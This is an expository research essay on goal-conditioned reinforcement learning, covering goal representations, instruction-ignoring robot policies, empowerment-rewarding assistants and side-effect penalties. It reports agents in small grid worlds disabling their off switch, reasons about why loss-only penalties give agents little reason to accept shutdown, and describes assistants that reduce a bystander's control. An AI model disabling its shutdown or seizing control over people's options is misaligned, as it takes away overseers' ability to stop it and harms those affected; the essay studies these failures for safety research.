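Knowing the exact distance to a goal can be useless for choosing an action. Hyeon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations*, give the example of an agent that stands on a line of integers and can step up or down by 1. If the description of the goal keeps only its distance, a goal one step up looks the same as a goal one step down, so the agent cannot tell which way to go.

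They call a description value-sufficient if one can compute the optimal value from it and the current state, and action-sufficient if it preserves everything about the goal that helps predict the optimal action. For a value-sufficient description Z, they prove that the missing information is

I(A; G | S, V) − I(A; Z | S, V)

Here S, A, G and V are the state, optimal action, goal and value. The first term is the information the goal gives about the action once we know the value, and the second is how much of that information the description keeps.

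In the six-state world, a description that keeps only the distance to the goal loses the most information about the correct action at the hub, H. From H, the goals B, C and T are all one step away but require three different actions, and A and D are both two steps away in opposite directions. If all six goals are equally likely, choosing the correct action at H takes 1.92 bits of information about the goal, and the distance-only description lacks 1.13 of them. At B it lacks 0.33 bits. At A it lacks none, because every other goal lies to the right.

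This is consistent with the proof by Park, Mann and Levine that a goal's column of distances supports an optimal policy, because the whole column lets the agent compare neighboring states. The problem arises when a network compresses the column into a description that only has to predict the current state's value.

Hyeon and colleagues checked how much this matters in a 4-by-4 grid with two movable cubes, where they could compute everything exactly. Success correlated much more strongly with how much action information was missing than with how much value information was missing. Descriptions that kept only the direction of the goal, discarding its distance, tended to succeed, while those that kept only the value failed.

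They then tested robot-arm tasks from OGBench, using agents in which one policy picks an intermediate goal and a second policy tries to reach it. Most such agents take the description of the intermediate goal from the value function. Training the description together with the second policy instead raised success from 16% to 41% on a task with three cubes, and from 1% to 28% with four. On a cube task with camera images as input, success rose from 5% to 53%. The value functions' estimates increased reliably along optimal routes to the goal, so errors in those estimates did not cause the lower success rates.

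A critic can therefore hold an accurate map while the part that reaches the policy is too poor to steer by. A policy could also reach every goal while encoding only directions, and a search for the map in that policy would find nothing. Hyeon and colleagues prove that a policy close to its best possible training loss must have a nearly action-sufficient description of the goal, but such a description need not contain any distances.

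### Robots and language models without a usable instruction

Researchers have tested meaningless commands more directly on vision-language-action models, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. These models mostly learn by imitating demonstrations instead of training a critic. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) compared six trained models in simulation, keeping the initial scene fixed and changing only the instruction. Given an empty instruction, all six models started moving the robot in every episode, and five often completed an unrequested task. Further training to hold still on such inputs stopped the unrequested tasks, but the robot did not reliably stay still, and it still started moving when the instruction was infeasible.

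In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), a model received a meaningless string of letters instead of an instruction to put salad dressing in a basket, and the robot made nearly the same movements as before. When the salad dressing was missing from the scene, the robot still reached for the usual place and closed its gripper on air. Instructions may matter little even when a robot succeeds. In *LangForce* (2026), a model trained without instructions succeeded in 44.6% of attempts across 24 tasks, compared with 47.8% for one trained with them, because the training and test scenes were so alike that the model could identify the task from the image alone.

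In the decomposition, u is large and w is small for these models, but the networks still encode the instruction. When *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) changed the instruction in a fixed scene, the actions decoded from the models' intermediate layers changed, yet the instruction contributed only weakly to the final action. This closely resembles the case where a probe can find a map that does not steer the agent, except that here the information that has little effect is the goal.

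These results show that a goal-independent habit can survive training on many goals, but not that the habit leads to central states. An imitator without a goal falls back on what the demonstrators usually did, which can be the opposite of seeking control. Suppose an imitator in the six-state world learned from agents that walk straight to their goals, with every state-goal pair equally common. Without a goal, it copies their average behavior. At H, it steps left a third of the time, steps right a third, stays a sixth and enters the trap a sixth. Starting from H, it takes 13.2 steps on average to enter the trap. A greedy actor that is also without a goal never enters it.

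*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) placed a language model in grid worlds where a locked door blocked the way to the goal, and the model successfully fetched the key first. When the researchers removed the door, the key was useless, but its presence still systematically influenced the model's behavior. This resembles instrumental behavior, but the researchers conjecture that the model associates keys with progress, as in video games. If so, the influence comes from earlier training and would probably persist in a world where the key gave the agent no additional control. Comparing a useless key with an unfamiliar object that does open doors would show whether the model responds to learned associations or to the control an object provides.

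### Counting visits to central states

No published experiment appears to have measured how often a goal-conditioned agent visits central states under meaningless or held-out goals.

1. Build a grid small enough to compute every state's out-closeness exactly. Include a trap, and a closet right beside the hub. The closet is close to everything, but no shortest route to anywhere else passes through it, so an agent that spends time there is not just passing through.
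2. Train contrastive agents on many goals, leaving out all the goals in one region. In some runs, make a few remote goals much more common, so that the most visited states are not the most central ones.
3. Command training goals, held-out goals and several kinds of meaningless goals: an unreachable position, a random encoding, an encoding at right angles to the others, and the average encoding ψ̄. The policy network usually takes the goal itself as input, so for the last three the agent has to act greedily on the critic's scores.
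4. Record how long the agent stays in each state, and how many steps it adds to the shortest route when the goal is real.
5. Subtract from each action's score its average over a few hundred goals. This removes u. For the policy network, subtract the average from the logarithms of the action probabilities. Then repeat the previous two steps.

The fifth step is safe in the six-state world. If the critic is accurate and places every other state 100 steps from the trap, removing u does not change the action chosen in any state for any goal. If removing u from a trained critic makes the agent stop visiting hubs, u caused the visits.

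The results need a baseline, because agents with no preference for hubs still spend a lot of time there. The table shows what three agents would do from H if their goal carried no information.

| How the agent picks actions | Average steps until the trap | Share of that time spent at H |
|---|---|---|
| Highest u | never enters | all of it |
| Copies the average recorded action | 13.2 | 45% |
| At random | 14.0 | 29% |

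An agent that spends 45% of its time at the hub, well above chance, may be drawn to central states, or it may be copying how often its training data visits the hub. Comparing runs with different goal frequencies would distinguish the two, because only copied behavior would change with the visit frequencies in the data.

Larger worlds need a different measure, because exact out-closeness can't be computed there. Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, train a set of skills and use their average value from a state as an estimated lower bound on the state's empowerment. They report results in a simplified Minecraft-like game and with simulated robots. Their agents reach empowered states because a separate policy is rewarded with this estimate. The missing experiment is to compute the same estimate, leave it out of the reward, and check whether agents trained only to reach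 goals drift toward states where it is high.

The critic and the policy network may favor different actions. If greedy actions on the critic's scores lead to the hub but the policy network's actions do not, the pull toward the hub exists in the critic but has not affected the agent's behavior. If only the policy network's actions lead to the hub, the cause is how that network generalizes to unfamiliar goals, and correcting the critic after training would not remove the pull.

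## Making agents seek or avoid central states on purpose

Ordinary goal-reaching gives an agent no reason to stay at a hub, but a designer can add one by including a goal-independent term in the reward. Suppose an agent in the six-state world earns 1 for every step at its goal, plus κ times the out-closeness of its current state. At γ = 0.9, an agent whose goal is the trap, T, will stay at H instead once κ exceeds about 1.4, while an agent whose goal is A will do so only once κ exceeds about 12. With a weak bonus, the agent therefore appears cautious about traps, and it appears attracted to hubs only when the bonus is strong.

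An agent trained with κ = 12 would be a useful positive control for the experiment that counts visits to central states. If the counts can't distinguish it from an ordinary agent, a null result from an ordinary agent means little. Researchers have used goal-independent terms both as penalties and as bonuses, though the bonuses usually reward a human's control instead of the agent's own.

### Rewarding an assistant for a human's influence

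Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, train an assistant that is never told what the human wants. Its reward is the human's effective empowerment, here the mutual information between the human's current action and the state at a random future time. They estimate it with contrastive encoders:

1. Record the human and the assistant acting together. Draw a state s, the assistant's action a_R, the human's action a_H, and a later state g, with the usual geometric waiting time.
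2. Train an encoder φ(s, a_R, a_H) against a goal encoder ψ(g) with the symmetrized loss.
3. Train another encoder, φ′(s, a_R), against the same ψ. It does not receive the human's action.
4. Subtract the two scores for the state g that actually followed:

(φ(s, a_R, a_H) − φ′(s, a_R)) · ψ(g) = log p(g | s, a_R, a_H) − log p(g | s, a_R) + constant

5. Give the assistant this difference as its reward, improve its policy by ordinary reinforcement learning, and repeat with new data.

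Both scores contain −log p(g), so it cancels in their difference. Averaged over the human's actions and their outcomes, this difference is the mutual information plus a constant. The constant does not change the best policy as long as the assistant can't change the length of episodes.

Suppose the human in H picks each of the four moves equally often, and a box blocks the way to C, so that stepping right leaves them in H. After one step, they are in H half the time, in B a quarter of the time and in T a quarter of the time. Ending in B or T is worth log₂(1/0.25) = 2 bits and ending in H is worth log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit, which averages 1.5 bits. If the assistant removes the box, every move is worth 2 bits, so the assistant earns more without learning whether the human wanted to go to C.

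The estimate depends on the human's current behavior. If the human always steps right from H, knowing their action does not improve the prediction, so their estimated influence is zero and the assistant gets no reward for clearing their path.

The objective can also work against the human. Suppose a human moves at random, and we measure their influence only by where each move lands. From H, the discounted sum of the human's influence is 8.6 bits at γ = 0.9. If the assistant seals the entrance to T, the human's influence at H drops from 2 bits to 1.5, but the sum rises to 14.3 bits because they never fall into the trap. The assistant therefore gets more reward for sealing the entrance, whether or not the human wanted to go in. In a more familiar example from Myers, Ellis and colleagues, a family that has a child gives up many holiday destinations, but an assistant should not prevent them from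 having one.

#### Results in games

The contrastive method's main competitor was AvE (Du et al., 2020), which estimates empowerment from how widely random action sequences spread out. Both were tested on a grid where a simulated human walks to a goal and the assistant can move blocks out of the way. With two blocks, they eventually did equally well, though the contrastive method learned more slowly. With five, seven or ten blocks, the contrastive method did much better, and AvE did worse than an assistant that acted at random.

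The second test was Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver dishes together. A network trained by imitation took the human's role. The table gives average scores in three kitchens.

| Kitchen | Contrastive estimate | Random assistant | Inferring the human's reward | AvE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 59.4 | 60.3 | 36.7 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 5.7 |
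| Cramped room | 91.3 | 69.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 |

The random assistant is the harder baseline because it matched or beat the other two methods. The contrastive method outperformed it by 21% to 40%. In one kitchen, the contrastive assistant learned to wait until the human had put an onion in a pot and then add another to the same pot, although a different pot was nearly full.

In an ablation, Myers, Ellis and colleagues rewarded only the human's influence at the current step, and the assistant did far worse in the grid. This is some evidence that the original assistant was steering toward states where the human would have influence later. They prove that, when γ is close to 1, effective empowerment gives a lower bound on the human's average reward over a wide spread of possible goals. The proof assumes that the human can eventually reach every state, so it does not cover a world with a trap.

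#### A version for coding assistants

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to language models that suggest code. They reasoned that a programmer typing predictable code has little influence on the outcome, so the assistant should write that part and stop at the next real decision. For each training example, they used a language model to find the longest stretch of the programmer's own text whose probability stayed above a threshold. They then trained the assistant to suggest exactly that stretch.

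In a study with 18 programmers, 78% preferred this assistant to one whose suggestions stopped at 20 tokens. They accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% for the other assistant, and it made fewer of them (about 208 per person, compared with 333). Each participant worked on a single short problem, so the study is weak evidence about larger projects. The method also drops the contrastive encoders, so it no longer contains a map. It considers only the programmer's next token and uses that token's unpredictability as an upper bound on influence. The study is evidence that people like assistants that leave decisions to them, but not that an assistant can find central states in a large world.

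### Charging for lost reachability

Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018, is a penalty for side effects. With R(x; y) for the discounted reachability of y from x, as defined earlier, the penalty compares the agent's state s with a baseline state s′, such as the one it would be in had it done nothing:

d(s; s′) = (1/n) · Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0), summed over all n states y

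The agent receives its task reward minus β times a penalty d. In the six-state world, the reachability R is γ raised to the temporal distance, so the penalty subtracts one row of the reachability map from another and counts only losses of reachability.

Suppose the agent steps from H into T, and the baseline is staying at H. The rows at γ = 0.9 are as follows.

| | A | B | H | C | D | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
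| from H | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.9 |
| from T | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| loss | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0 |

The losses add up to 4.42, so the penalty is 4.42/6 = 0.737. The penalty for stepping from H to B is only 0.060, because the agent can undo that step. If its goal is T, the agent still enters the trap as long as the reward for arriving exceeds 0.737β.

Attainable utility preservation (AUP), from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaces the states y with a set of auxiliary reward functions, which may be random. Let Q_i(s, a) be the most discounted reward of type i that the agent can collect after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. The agent is trained on

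R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| / Σ Q_i(s, ∅)

POWER averages these optimal values, but AUP compares them one by one. AUP therefore penalizes an action that swaps some options for equally good ones, even though POWER stays the same.

The absolute value penalizes gains as well as losses. If each state has its own auxiliary goal and we again average differences in γ^d, the penalty is 0.092 for moving from B to H or back. Relative reachability gives 0.032 toward the hub and 0.060 away from it.

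The reason to penalize gains in reachability is shutdown. If T means being switched off, and an agent at H will end up in T unless it steps aside to C, then the baseline is T. The penalty for stepping aside is 0.032 under relative reachability, since the agent loses access to almost nothing, and 0.755 with absolute differences, since it gains access to nearly the whole map. An agent penalized only for losses has little reason to accept being switched off. Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalizing gains can also discourage desirable changes.

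#### Results in small grids

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli tested these choices in five small worlds. The agent could push a crate irreversibly into a corner, walk into a person, disable its off switch, rescue a vase from a conveyor belt and then put it back, or stop a pallet it should have left alone. The full AUP agent planned with a perfect model, comparing the consequences of acting with those of doing nothing at that step.

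| Agent | Baseline | Pays for | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | none | nothing | crate, person, off switch |
| Relative reachability | never having acted | losses | off switch, vase |
| AUP variant | starting state | losses and gains | off switch, pallet |
| AUP variant | never having acted | losses and gains | vase |
| AUP variant | doing nothing at this step | losses | off switch |
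| AUP without a model | doing nothing at this step | losses and gains | off switch |
| Full AUP | doing nothing at this step | losses and gains | nothing |

The version without a model failed because it compared acting with doing nothing over only the next step. The agent had two steps to disable the switch. Disabling it at the first step looked almost the same as doing nothing, because an agent that did nothing could still disable it at the second.

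Five random auxiliary rewards were enough in the crate world. The penalty's strength, λ, mattered more. With λ above 1, the agent never reached the goal, because doing so ended the episode. The end of an episode is a trap from which no auxiliary reward is available, so the agent's net reward for arriving was 1 − λ, which is negative.

#### Results in SafeLife

In 2019, Wainwright and Eckersley released *SafeLife 1.0*, a set of large worlds built on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live and die by simple rules and small disturbances spread. They thought both penalties needed more research before anyone could use them there. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) made AUP work with a single auxiliary reward. The agent explored at random for 100,000 steps, and a network compressed each observation to one number, which became the reward.

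Side effects here are disturbances to green cells, which the task reward ignores. AUP cut side effects to 28% of the level of an agent with no penalty on one task and to 39% on another, where it also earned 11% more task reward. On the other two tasks it cut them to 63% and about 75%, and it earned less reward on the first of these. A simpler agent that was penalized for any change from the starting state caused fewer side effects in the static worlds but usually earned no reward in the one where new cells kept appearing.

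A single auxiliary reward corresponds to only one column of the reachability map. It can still work because some actions lower the values in almost every column. In the six-state world, a goal picked at random would have a five-in-six chance of showing a large loss from entering T. But one column could not identify H as a hub, so success in SafeLife is evidence that agents can avoid traps without knowing which states are central.

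### Choosing the baseline

The pallet and vase failures both come from the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues found the same problem in a sushi restaurant, where agents that had to preserve the starting state took a dish off the belt before a hungry customer could eat it. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that step solved both problems, and *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) still uses that baseline.

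Penalizing an agent by comparing its actions with inaction can give the wrong penalty. Krakovna and colleagues describe a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. The agent is then not penalized for spilling coffee, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, add the case of an agent that opens the front door to go shopping, so that the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, and closing the door does not reduce the penalty. They also argue that in chaotic environments every action leads to a very different outcome from inaction, so a strong penalty stops the agent from acting and a weak one allows real damage. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) treats the baseline as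 whatever happens by default, which need not be safe, and leaves open how to choose it.

### Choosing and learning the auxiliary goals

Computing relative reachability exactly requires the distance between every pair of states, which Krakovna and colleagues considered practical only in small grids. They suggested using a set of representative states instead. A contrastive critic with the self-score correction could supply those distances, but its errors would carry over into the penalty.

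The worst errors come from misjudging the distance out of a trap. A symmetric embedding makes T appear one step from H in both directions, which cuts the penalty for entering T from 0.737 to 0.074. A quasimetric network that puts every other state 100 steps from T does better, but at γ = 0.99 it still gives a penalty of 0.52 when the correct value is 0.82.

Random errors have the opposite effect, because neither max(·, 0) nor an absolute value lets them cancel. If each value of R has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.05, a harmless action gets an average penalty of about 0.028 under relative reachability and 0.056 with absolute differences. The penalty for doing nothing is always zero because the agent compares it with itself, so noise in the map discourages acting.

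The SafeLife experiments suggest that learning quality matters more than the number of auxiliary rewards. Agents with four or eight did no better than agents with one, which surprised Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli because more rewards had helped in the small grids. Rewards built from a richer compression of the observations were harder to learn and mostly led to more side effects. Raising λ made the agents more cautious, and eventually they stopped moving.

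### Choosing whose control counts

Both penalties measure which states the agent itself can reach. If an agent locks a person in a room and keeps the key, it can still reach nearly every state it could before, since it can unlock the door. Both penalties are therefore close to zero, even though the person has lost access to most of the states they could reach.

An assistant can instead be trained to increase a human's control, but this can reduce another person's control. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained assistants in 5-by-5 grids to maximize one user's effective empowerment while a bystander pursued their own goals. In 27% to 56% of the layouts, depending on the assistant's abilities, the bystander ended up with less control than under an assistant that acted at random. One assistant stopped on the bystander's goal, and another left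 the bystander trapped in a corner where the user never needed to go. Assistants that inferred and pursued the user's goal did no better, and when they could also freeze the bystander, they reduced the bystander's control in 96% of layouts.

Yang and colleagues then rewarded the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment. Among 106 layouts where the original assistant had harmed the bystander, the new assistant increased the bystander's control in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user collected significantly less reward.

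A sum also allows one person's gain to pay for another's loss. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a measure that limits such trades. For each goal g that a person might have, they compute C_g, the discounted probability that the person reaches it, given a model of how people behave. The person's power is

I = log₂ Σ C_g², summed over possible goals

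Squaring favors goals that the person can reach reliably. If the goals are the six states and the person takes shortest paths, C_g is γ^d, and the person's power is 2.25 bits at H, 1.99 at A and 0 at T. Power is computed from the same row as out-closeness.

Heitzig and Potham combine several people's values of I as −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI), where a larger ξ gives more weight to the least powerful. With ξ = 1, two people at H score 1.25 and two people at A score 0.99. One person at H and one in the trap score −0.28, so an assistant would rather move both people to the end of the corridor than let one of them fall in. The proposal is theoretical, and its framework assumes that no state recurs, so even the six-state world would need a clock added to its state. It also assumes the assistant already has an accurate model of the world and of how people act in it, which a learned map would have to supply.
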